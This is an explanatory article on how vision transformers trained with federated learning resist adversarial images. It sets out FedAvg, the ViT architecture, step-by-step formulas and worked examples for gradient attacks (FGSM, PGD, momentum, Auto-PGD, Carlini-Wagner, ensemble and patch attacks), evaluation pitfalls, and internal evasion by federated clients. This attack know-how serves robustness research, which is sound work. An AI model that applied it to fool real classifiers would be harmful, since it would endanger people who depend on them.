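# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers trained under federated learning

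## What are the parts of a federated vision transformer, and what is an adversarial image?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or cars. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. A vision transformer (ViT) is an image-recognition model that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a model misclassify it.

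In federated learning, each client needs a copy of the model to train it, and a dishonest client can use that copy to work out which alterations to an image fool the model. The other clients run the same model or a very similar one, so an image that fools one copy may well fool theirs.

### One round of federated training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard combining rule, federated averaging or FedAvg. Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds a set of weights $w_t$, the numbers that training adjusts. It picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the complete set. Client $k$ splits its $n_k$ local examples into small batches. For each batch it moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss,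 a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. After one or more passes over its data the client has its own version of the weights, $w^k_{t+1}$, and uploads it. The server then takes a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in the round and $n$ is the total number of examples they hold, so a client with 300 examples counts three times as much as one with 100. The server sends out $w_{t+1}$ and the next round begins.

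Plain FedAvg leaves the server little room to withhold part of the model from clients, and an early experiment suggests why. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their weights. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. FedAvg depends on this effect in every round, so the clients have to begin each round from the same complete set of weights.

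Only some clients receive the model in any given round, but the selection repeats, and clients also need the model in order to use it. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) describes a setting in which the server broadcasts each updated model to all clients. Every client therefore has every weight in its own memory, where its owner can copy them. Queyrut and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" attacker who does this while following the protocol exactly. Such a client alters no messages, so there is nothing irregular for the server to detect.

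Clients usually hold different kinds of data. For example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs cars. Researchers call such data non-IID, whereas data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if each client's examples are a random sample of the whole dataset. A common way to simulate non-IID data is to give each of five clients pictures from only two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs. Local training then fits each client's copy of the model to its own two classes, so the copies become less alike and averaging them produces a worse model.

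### From pixels to a class

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches. The input is usually a colour image with height $H$ and width $W$ of 224 pixels, and experimenters enlarge the 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 images to match. Patches with a side of $P = 16$ pixels give $N = HW/P^2 = 224 \cdot 224 / 16^2 = 196$ patches, in a 14-by-14 grid. Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, so it becomes a list of 768 numbers.

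The first trained operation is the patch embedding, a linear operation that multiplies each of these lists by the same matrix $\mathbf{E}$ to turn each patch into a vector of length $D$. In ViT-Base, a version with 86 million parameters, $D$ also happens to be 768, and $\mathbf{E}$ accounts for about 590,000 of the parameters.

To the 196 patch vectors the model adds one more, the class token. This is a learned vector that is the same for every picture at the start, and later layers fill it with information about the picture as a whole. The model also has to keep track of where each patch came from, so it adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 vectors. The result, $\mathbf{z}_0$, is the input to the rest of the network. It is a stack of $N + 1$ vectors, numbered from 0:

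$$\mathbf{z}_0^{(0)} = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{p}_0, \qquad \mathbf{z}_0^{(i)} = \mathbf{x}_p^i\,\mathbf{E} + \mathbf{p}_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ is the class token, $\mathbf{x}_p^i$ is the list of pixel values in patch $i$, $\mathbf{E}$ has $P^2 C$ rows and $D$ columns ($C = 3$ colours), and $\mathbf{p}_0$ to $\mathbf{p}_N$ are the position embeddings, each of length $D$.

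A stack of identical blocks follows, 12 of them in ViT-Base. Each block starts with self-attention, the operation by which the vectors exchange information. From every vector the model computes a query, a key and a value, and collects them in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ gives a score for each patch's query with the key of every patch. Dividing by the square root of the key length $d_k$ keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Each patch then receives the sum of all the values, multiplied by these weights. A patch in one corner can therefore affect a patch in the opposite corner in the first block. Convolutional networks (CNNs), the older standard design for images, combine only neighbouring pixels in their early layers.

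ViT-Base runs twelve such attention operations, or heads, side by side in every block. The second half of the block is a small two-layer network, the MLP, which handles each vector separately. Both halves first rescale their input by layer normalisation (LN) and then add their output to what came in:

$$\mathbf{A} = \mathbf{Z}_{\text{in}} + \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{Z}_{\text{in}})), \qquad \mathbf{Z}_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{A} + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{A}))$$

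where $\mathbf{Z}_{\text{in}}$ holds the vectors that enter the block, $\mathbf{A}$ is the result of its first half, $\mathbf{Z}_{\text{out}}$ goes on to the next block, and MSA is the multi-head self-attention. After the last block only the class token goes on to the classification head. In a model that someone has adapted to a particular task, the head is a single linear layer that produces one score per class, and the highest score is the prediction.

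### Why federated learning uses ViTs

The main advantage of ViTs in federated learning is that they lose less accuracy than older networks when client data are non-IID. In *Rethinking Architecture Design for Tackling Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used FedAvg to train ViT-S, a small ViT, and ResNet-50, a CNN of similar size, on CIFAR-10 split so that each client had two classes. ResNet-50 reached 59.68% accuracy and ViT-S reached 97.02%. ViT-S passed 91.5% within four rounds, but ResNet-50 did not reach that accuracy in all 100 rounds of training.

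Qu and colleagues credit self-attention for this, but that explanation looks doubtful. *Handling Data Heterogeneity via Architectural Design for Federated Visual Recognition* (Pieri, Restom and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 models on the same kind of split and found the same gap, with 96.8% for ViT-S and 59.9% for ResNet-50. But ConvFormer, which uses convolutions and no self-attention, also scored 96.8%. Much of the problem seems to come from batch normalisation, a rescaling step in ResNet-50 whose statistics depend on which pictures a client holds. When Pieri and colleagues replaced it with layer normalisation in a model called PoolFormer, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 91.5%.

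Pretraining matters at least as much. Both comparisons began with models that already knew ImageNet, a large public image collection. Without that head start, Swin-T, a relative of the ViT, fell from 96.40% to 64.50% in Qu and colleagues' test. Work from 2026 points the same way:

- *Taming Preconditioner Drift* (2026) reports 47.55% for a ViT-Tiny trained from scratch on a strongly skewed split of CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), where the CNN ResNet-18 reached 64.16% with the same training method.
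- In *FedMIX-P* (2026), a pretrained ViT-Base scored 90.65% on CIFAR-100 and a ViT-Tiny trained from scratch 51.56%, though the difference in size must explain some of that.
- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FedACT*, saw ViT-Tiny under plain FedAvg drop from 58.24% to 44.48% on CIFAR-10 as the skew grew. On the most skewed split their own local training method brought it to 68.05%.
- On an easier task a pretrained ViT barely beats ResNet-50. Lokesh, Akshaya Prathiksha and colleagues (2026), in *FedPome*, classified pomegranate diseases with pretrained models on severely skewed data and got 98.63% from ViT-B/16 and 97.66% from ResNet-50, a gap of five pictures in a test set of 512. Architecture still mattered there: MobileViT-S, a small hybrid of convolutions and self-attention, fell to 87.30%, while EfficientNetV2-S, a CNN, reached 99.41%.

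Pretrained ViTs have an advantage over ResNet-50 on uneven data, but its size varies with the task, and a ViT trained from scratch may not have it. Papers use the word "robust" both for this advantage and for resistance to attack, which is a different property. *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2026) cites an earlier, non-federated comparison in which ResNet-50 and a ViT of matching capacity were about equally resistant to attack after training on adversarial images under the same procedure.

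### What counts as an adversarial image

Let $x$ be a picture with correct label $y$, and let $f$ be the classifier. An adversarial image $x_{adv}$ is one for which

$$f(x_{adv}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|x_{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Under the second condition, no colour value of any pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Queyrut and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.031 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.062 for ImageNet images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is roughly 8 and 16 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Some attacks instead limit the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, which allows a few pixels to change a lot if the rest stay the same. A sticker on a road sign, a danger Queyrut and colleagues mention, breaks the per-pixel limit because it completely repaints a small area. Protection measured under a small $\epsilon$ may therefore not extend to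 stickers.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked pictures that it classifies correctly, and interpreting it requires knowing which pictures were counted and which attack was used. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 pictures correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 20 of those 80. Robust accuracy is 60% if counted over all 100 pictures, or 75% if counted over only the 80 that were classified correctly before the attack. Queyrut and colleagues use the second method, on 1,000 correctly classified pictures, so their figure is 100% before any attack and can exceed the model's clean accuracy. The choice of attack matters even more. Their undefended ViT-L/16, a large ViT, had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 57.2% against a single-step attack and 1.2% against a twenty-step attack.

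### What the attacker can read

The strength of an attack depends on how much of the victim's model the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker can see the architecture, the weights and all intermediate results. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and look at the outputs. With grey-box access, the attacker can read only part of the model, for instance because the device keeps the first layers in an enclave, a protected area of the processor that the device's owner cannot read.

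Outside federated learning, white-box access is often a pessimistic assumption, since a company can keep its model's weights on its own servers. A federated client gets white-box access by taking part in training. Strictly, this access is only to its own copy of the model, and how much it helps the client attack another client depends on how similar their copies are.

### Evasion, poisoning and inversion

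In an evasion attack, an attacker gives adversarial images to a finished model without changing its weights. In a poisoning attack, a client sends the server harmful updates during training, either to make the shared model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a chosen mistake later. In an inversion attack, someone who can read a client's updates, typically the server, tries to reconstruct the private images used to produce them. These categories can overlap, because a client can also poison the shared model by using adversarial images in its own local training.

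Evasion and inversion rely on different gradients of the loss, which depends on both the weights and the pixels. The weight gradient, which training uses, describes how the loss would change if the weights changed and the image stayed fixed. The input gradient describes how the loss would change if the pixels changed and the weights stayed fixed.

The patch embedding shows the difference in two lines. Write $g_i$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the vector of patch $i$ in $\mathbf{z}_0$. Because the embedding is linear,

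$$\nabla_{\mathbf{E}}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\mathbf{x}_p^i)^\top g_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_p^i}\mathcal{L} = g_i\,\mathbf{E}^\top$$

The weight gradient on the left has the pixels as a factor. A client computes it on private pictures and uploads an update that is roughly a sum of such gradients over many training steps, so anyone who reads the upload could try to reconstruct the pictures from it. McMahan and colleagues noted an extreme case with text, where a simple model has one weight per word and the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. A sum of many gradients from a large, dense network is harder to attack, though they conceded that attacks remain possible.

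The input gradient on the right has the weights $\mathbf{E}$ as a factor. An attacker can compute it using their own image, without anyone else's data. For each pixel, it gives the direction of change that increases the model's error. Anyone with the weights can calculate input gradients, even if the device never computes them in normal use.

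## How does a client use the model's gradients to build an adversarial image?

For a 224-by-224 image, the input gradient has 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value. The attacks below differ mainly in how they turn those numbers into a small change to the image. None of the attacks is specific to federated learning. The measurements in this section come from centrally trained models, but they apply equally to a client attacking its own copy.

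### One step along the gradient

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) changes every colour value once, by the full amount allowed:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, $+1$ or $-1$. If $g_j$ is the gradient at colour value $j$ and $\delta_j$ is the change there, then for small changes the loss rises by about $\sum_j g_j \delta_j$. Each $\delta_j$ can vary independently from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, so the sum is largest when every $\delta_j$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_j$, regardless of how large $g_j$ is. The loss then rises by about $\epsilon \sum_j |g_j|$. This sum has 150,528 terms, so changes too small to see can add up to a large increase in the loss.

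Two pixels are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a classifier computes the score $s = 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$, where a positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "car". A picture of a dog has $x_1 = x_2 = 0.6$, so its score is 0.1 and the classifier is right. With the usual logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{s}}\,(2, -1) \approx (-0.95,\ 0.48)$$

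Based on the signs, the attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. With $\epsilon = 0.04$, the new picture is $(0.56, 0.64)$ and its score is $1.12 - 0.64 - 0.5 = -0.02$, which means "car". Changing only the first pixel would have left the score at 0.02, which still means "dog".

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original picture staying valid over the whole distance $\epsilon$. In the two-pixel classifier, the gradient's signs never change, so the method is exact. In a ViT, the gradient can change direction well before the distance reaches $\epsilon$, so a single large step may overshoot.

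### Many smaller steps

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(i)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(i)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the picture after $i$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any colour value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 1. The attack starts from the original picture or from a random point within the limit. Each step uses the gradient at $x^{(i)}$. If the attacker kept using the gradient at the original picture, every step would point the same way and PGD would be the same as FGSM split into smaller steps.

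On the two-pixel classifier, four steps of 0.01 lower the score to 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and then $-0.02$, the same score FGSM reached. A fifth step would take the pixels to 0.55 and 0.65, and the projection would return them to 0.56 and 0.64.

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, used $\epsilon = 0.031$ (about 8/255) and 20 steps of 0.00155 on CIFAR-10, and Queyrut and colleagues later adopted the same values. The steps add up to exactly 0.031, so an attack that starts at the original image can change a colour value by the full limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all 20 steps. If 15 steps raise the value and 5 lower it, the net change is 0.0155, half the limit.

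*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives PGD more room, with a limit of 8/255 and 20 steps of 2/255 each. A pixel can reach the limit in four steps, which leaves sixteen for corrections. Both attacks are "PGD with 20 steps", but their results are not directly comparable.

The Momentum Iterative Method (MIM) adds a memory of earlier gradients:

$$g^{(i+1)} = \mu\, g^{(i)} + \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(i)}, y)}{\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(i)}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(i)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(g^{(i+1)}\big)\Big)$$

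The fraction scales each new gradient so that the absolute values of its entries add up to one. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep at each step. At $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to plain repeated FGSM, and at $\mu = 1$, the value that Mahmood and colleagues chose, earlier gradients keep their full weight. The accumulated gradients carry the image past small bumps in the loss where PGD might get stuck.

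Auto-PGD (APGD) removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with large steps to explore and halves them when progress stalls. At a series of checkpoints $w_1, w_2, \dots$ it counts how many steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, and halves the step size if

$$\sum_{i=w_{j-1}}^{w_j - 1} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{L}(x^{(i+1)}) > \mathcal{L}(x^{(i)})\big] < \rho\,(w_j - w_{j-1})$$

With the usual $\rho = 0.75$, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 15 steps in a stretch of 20 are successful. It also halves the step size if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last checkpoint, and it can resume from the best image found so far.

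The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) approaches the problem from the other side. It looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, by minimising

$$\big\|x' - x\big\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(Z_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x'),\, -\kappa\Big), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh \omega + 1)$$

$Z_i$ is the model's raw score for class $i$. The first term is the Euclidean size of the change. The second term falls as the correct class's score drops relative to the highest wrong-class score, and stops falling once the wrong class's score is higher by $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ requires a more confident mistake. The attacker adjusts $\omega$ instead of the pixels because $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh \omega + 1)$ always lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the image valid. A binary search finds the constant $c$ that balances the two terms.

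Mahmood and colleagues ran these attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that each model had classified correctly. The models included Big Transfer (BiT), a family of large CNNs with the same kind of pretraining as the ViTs. The robust accuracies were:

| Model | FGSM | PGD | MIM | C&W | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 39.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 56.3% | 1.2% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
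| BiT-M-R101x3 (CNN) | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-164 (CNN) | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An undefended ViT therefore gives no protection against a client with access to the model. The gap between FGSM and the stronger attacks is widest for the BiT model, which PGD fools every time. The same architecture scored only 1.2% against FGSM on CIFAR-100, so its apparent robustness to FGSM didn't extend to a similar dataset.

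### Attacking a ViT and a convolutional network together

A defender might use both a ViT and a CNN, picking one at random to classify each image. Mahmood and colleagues studied this kind of ensemble because images built to fool one of the two models often fail on the other. On ImageNet, images built on a ViT-L/16 fooled the CNN, a large BiT model, 26.3% of the time, and images built on the BiT model fooled the ViT 13.5% of the time. An attacker who targets only the ViT would succeed on average in $(100 + 26.3)/2 = 63.15\%$ of cases, which leaves the ensemble with a robust accuracy of 36.85%, compared with 0% for the ViT alone.

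But low transfer only shows that an image aimed at one model rarely fools the other by accident. Images that fool both may still exist within the limit, and an attacker with both sets of gradients can look for them. This is the idea of the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA), which steps along a blend of the two gradients:

$$x^{(i+1)} = x^{(i)} + \epsilon_s \cdot \text{sign}\big(G_{blend}(x^{(i)})\big), \qquad G_{blend} = \alpha_k \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_k}{\partial x} + \alpha_v\, \phi_v \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_v}{\partial x}$$

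Here, $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the CNN's loss, $\mathcal{L}_v$ is the ViT's loss, $\epsilon_s$ is the step size, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two arrays. The attacker chooses the weights $\alpha_k$ and $\alpha_v$. With more than two models, the blend has one term for each model.

The factor $\phi_v$ is a map of where the ViT's attention goes, which the attacker computes by a method known as attention rollout:

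$$\phi_v = \left(\prod_{l=1}^{n_l} \left[\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{h=1}^{n_h} \big(0.5\, W_{l,h} + 0.5\, I\big)\right]\right) \odot x$$

$W_{l,h}$ holds the attention weights of head $h$ in block $l$, $n_h$ is the number of heads in a block and $n_l$ is the number of blocks. The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each vector that skips the attention step. Averaging over heads and multiplying across blocks estimates how much each patch contributes to the final class token. The attacker enlarges these values from the patch grid to the size of the image and multiplies them by the pixels.

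Attention weights and pixel values are never negative, so $\phi_v$ cannot reverse the sign of the ViT's gradient. The attack uses only signs, so $\phi_v$ would make hardly any difference against a ViT alone. It matters in the blend because, where the two gradients have opposite signs at a pixel, the larger term determines the sign of the sum, and $\phi_v$ makes the ViT's term larger in the areas that influence its prediction most.

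The weights need careful tuning. On CIFAR-10, equal weights gave a robust accuracy of 0.1% for the BiT model and 94.9% for the ViT, an average of 47.5%. The attack had little effect on the ViT, presumably because the BiT model's gradient was much larger. With $\alpha_v = 0.9998$ and $\alpha_k = 0.0002$, the figures were 24.7% and 27.3%, an average of 26.0%, so the attack succeeded 74.0% of the time. No single ratio works for every pair of models. Against a ViT paired with ResNet-164, the best reported setting gave the CNN 99% of the weight and lowered the average to 15.0%.

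On CIFAR-100, the tuned attack succeeded 84.4% of the time. On ImageNet, the paper's text gives 91.8%, while its detailed results imply 87.3%. Either way, the 36.85% suggested by the transfer rates was far too optimistic.

The ensemble did help against attackers who could not see the models' weights. Mahmood and colleagues gave one such attacker all the CIFAR-10 training data and unlimited queries to train a substitute model and attack that instead. The ensemble kept a robust accuracy of 57%, about 26 points higher than a single model. A federated client that receives both models can attack them directly, so it doesn't need a substitute.

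### Altering a few patches

The attacks described so far change the whole image slightly, but an attacker can instead change a few patches completely. In *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the attacker may alter one to four of the 196 patches, with no limit on how much their pixels change.

The attacker begins by choosing the patch that receives the most attention. For patch $j$ the score is

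$$s_j = \sum_{h,i} a_j^{(l,h,i)}$$

where $a_j^{(l,h,i)}$ is the attention that patch $i$ pays to patch $j$ in head $h$ of block $l$. Fu and colleagues use the fifth block, because in later blocks each vector already mixes information from many patches. The attacker then repaints the patch over 250 gradient steps, which raise both the classification loss and the attention that the patch attracts. The two aims can conflict. When they do, the method removes the part of the attention gradient that works against the classification loss.

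The attention term strengthened the attack only with this correction. Repainting one patch cut the robust accuracy of DeiT-B, a ViT trained on ImageNet alone, to 22.12% when the attacker used only the classification loss, and to 18.95% with the corrected attention term. Adding the two losses without the correction left it at 63.46%.

When the attack used only the classification loss, one patch reduced accuracy to 6.25% for the smaller DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50. Two patches reduced it to 0.20% and 6.65%. Fu and colleagues conclude that ViTs are more vulnerable to this kind of attack, but their larger models were almost level, at 22.12% for DeiT-B and 22.64% for ResNet-152.

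The ranking also depends on how much the attacker may change each pixel in the patch. With a limit of 8/255, DeiT-S did better than ResNet-50 (66.83% against 51.16%), but with a limit of 128/255 it did worse (14.50% against 24.64%). The number of altered pixels had a similar effect. DeiT-S was 12 points ahead when the attacker changed 0.05% of the picture's pixels, all in one patch, and 16 points behind at 0.5%, which is nearly the whole patch.

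Most of the damage came from ordinary gradient steps on an unrestricted patch. Choosing the patch at random lowered DeiT-S's accuracy to 7.41%, almost as low as choosing it by attention did, and the attention term in the loss lowered accuracy by about three points. Self-attention may contribute, since it lets one extreme patch affect every other patch at once, but the evidence for this is only moderate.

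Training also affects how well a model withstands patch attacks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, tried a different patch attack, which pastes up to four patches from a fixed collection of textures, covering up to 10% of the picture. DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%, but only DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training picture into another. When ResNet-50 was trained with CutMix and a second augmentation method, its score rose to 52.4%.

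### Are ViTs harder to attack than convolutional networks?

According to Bai and colleagues, early studies that found ViTs more resistant to attack than CNNs had compared unequal models, such as a ViT with 86 million parameters and a ResNet-50 with 25 million. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same criticism. In a comparison of similarly sized models with ordinary training, DeiT-S scored slightly higher than ResNet-50 (22.1% against 17.8%) at the tiny limit $\epsilon = 0.001$, but both scored zero at the more usual ImageNet limit of 4/255.

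The two networks differ meaningfully only after adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial images generated during training. When Bai and colleagues trained both this way, they measured 35.50% for DeiT-S and 26.41% for ResNet-50. They then replaced ResNet-50's activation function, ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with GELU, the smooth function that transformers use. This raised ResNet-50 to 35.51%, so the transformer's apparent advantage had come from its activation function, which either design can use.

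Later comparisons don't produce a consistent winner:

- Mo and colleagues found small transformers about five points behind ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and about eleven ahead on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet with larger pictures. On full ImageNet a transformer and a wide ResNet were level, at 38.61% and 38.14%. However, they used their improved training recipe for the transformers and the default one for the CNNs.
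- Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, gave both designs the same recipe. ViT-S reached 44.0% and ConvNeXt-T, a modern CNN of similar size, 48.6%. Replacing the ViT's patch embedding with a few small convolutions raised it to 48.1%, against 49.5% for a ConvNeXt with a similar change. Against attacks that limit the Euclidean size of the change, which neither model had met in training, the modified ViT was ahead by 50.4% to 48.4%.
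- In *EasyRobust* (2025) an adversarially trained ViT-S/16 beats a ResNet-50 of similar size by 4.30 points, but that is the older design which a change of activation function had brought level in 2021.

The comparison by Singh and colleagues appears to be the newest with deliberately equal training, though more recent figures exist for models that were already trained. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists robust accuracies for 21 adversarially trained models on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Swin-L, a transformer whose attention covers local windows, scores 62.3%, and ConvNeXt-L, which has almost the same number of parameters, scores 60.1%, a difference of 22 pictures. The order reverses for models one size down that use convolutions in place of the patch embedding, with a ViT-B at 56.0% and a ConvNeXt-B at 58.5%.

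On current evidence, a ViT and a modern CNN of equal size are about equally robust on ImageNet if both are trained well, but the ViT is at a disadvantage on small datasets. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) reports poor results for ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 with every adversarial training method it tested and attributes this partly to training from scratch on too little data. Mo and colleagues found that ordinary pretraining on ImageNet added about 16 points to a ViT's robust accuracy after adversarial training.

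### What counts as a sound test

A defence can make the gradient less useful to an attacker without making the model more robust, for instance by flattening the loss around each image. Gradient attacks then fail even though adversarial images still exist, an effect called gradient masking. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes how stronger attacks broke many published defences that relied on gradient masking, and how the field responded with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks with fixed settings.

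AutoAttack combines four methods. Two are versions of APGD, one that raises the usual loss and one that pushes the image towards particular wrong classes. FAB looks for the smallest change that fools the model. Square Attack tries random changes while checking the model's outputs and uses no gradients, so masked gradients don't stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when AutoAttack's creators re-evaluated more than 50 defended models, robust accuracy was lower than in earlier tests in all but one case, often by more than ten points. Even models properly tested with PGD score somewhat lower against AutoAttack. For example, the adversarially trained DeiT-S of Bai and colleagues scored 40.32% against 100-step PGD and 35.50% against AutoAttack.

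*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models. But papers that report AutoAttack results don't always run the full test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, leaves out the FAB attack, runs 40 steps instead of 100 and covers a quarter of the test images. The paper acknowledges that some borderline images survive as a result.

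An attack's strength also depends on the software that implements it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises a comparison of 102 attacks, each scored by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. APGD was among the best, scoring 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library, but it scored 26% in another widely used library because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A defence tested with the second version would look much stronger than it is.

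A 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still follows, requires diverse attacks, a check that they have run long enough, and adaptive attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. AutoAttack helps with the first two requirements, but each defence needs a new adaptive attack. When a defence conceals layers of the model, an adaptive attack is indispensable because three of AutoAttack's four methods need the gradients that the defence withholds.

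## Does an image built on one client's model fool the other clients?

Under plain FedAvg, an image built on one client's model nearly always fools the other clients, because the attacker and the victim hold the same weights. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), an early survey, warned that federated learning increases the need for defences against white-box evasion. The attacker is weaker only if the clients end up with different models, and almost all the evidence on how much weaker comes from convolutional networks.

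### What one client knows about another

Kim, Madaan and colleagues call this threat an internal evasion attack in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023). A participant builds adversarial inputs on its own model and presents them to the other participants' models after training. For example, a spammer could join the training of a shared spam filter and then write messages that get past the other participants' filters.

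The attacker's knowledge depends on how the clients train. Under FedAvg, the attack is white-box. If each client trains alone on its own data, the attack is black-box, and the attacker has to substitute their own model for the victim's. Personalised federated learning is between the two, because clients train together but each gets a model fitted to its own data. Kim and colleagues treat this case as grey-box.

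The personalised method they tested is FedEM, which Marfoq, Neglia and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Federated Multi-Task Learning under a Mixture of Distributions*. FedEM assumes that each client's data are a mixture of $M$ underlying distributions. The clients jointly train one component model $h_{\theta_m}$ for each distribution, and client $c$ predicts with a weighted sum of their outputs:

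$$h_c(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_{c,m}\, h_{\theta_m}(x)$$

In each round, a client estimates the probability that each of its examples came from each distribution, based on how well each component predicts the example. It averages these probabilities over its examples to get its new mixture weights $\pi_{c,m}$. The client then trains every component, weighting each example by the probability that it belongs to that component, and the server averages each component across clients.

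In FedEM, an attacking client already has most of another client's model, because every client receives all the components and only the mixture weights are personal. Kim and colleagues used three components, whose weights add up to one, so the attacker is missing only two numbers.

### How often the attack succeeds

Kim and colleagues divided each image dataset unevenly among 40 clients (50 for CIFAR-100) and trained MobileNetV2, a small CNN designed for phones. Each client attacked every other client with ten steps of PGD, the repeated gradient attack described earlier, under a Euclidean limit of 4.5, which is large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 32-by-32 colour image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean change of only 1.74.

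For comparison, they also simulated an outsider who trains a separate model with FedAvg from a different random start. CelebA, in the table below, is a set of celebrity portraits that they sorted into 16 classes.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked by a participant | Attacked by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
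| CIFAR-10 | Local only | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| CelebA | FedAvg | 78% | 0% | 13% |
| CelebA | FedEM | 81% | 13% | 26% |
| CelebA | Local only | 61% | 37% | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedAvg | 31% | 1% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedEM | 34% | 3% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Local only | 29% | 4% | 2% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack hardly affects clients that trained alone, but their models already misclassify 62% of unaltered images. FedEM keeps most of the clean accuracy and a little of the robustness. On CIFAR-100, no training method gives meaningful protection.

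The outsider's results on CIFAR-10 are nearly as good as the participant's, so taking part in training helps the attacker little when the FedAvg model has no defence. But this outsider is strong, because they can train a complete federated model of their own.

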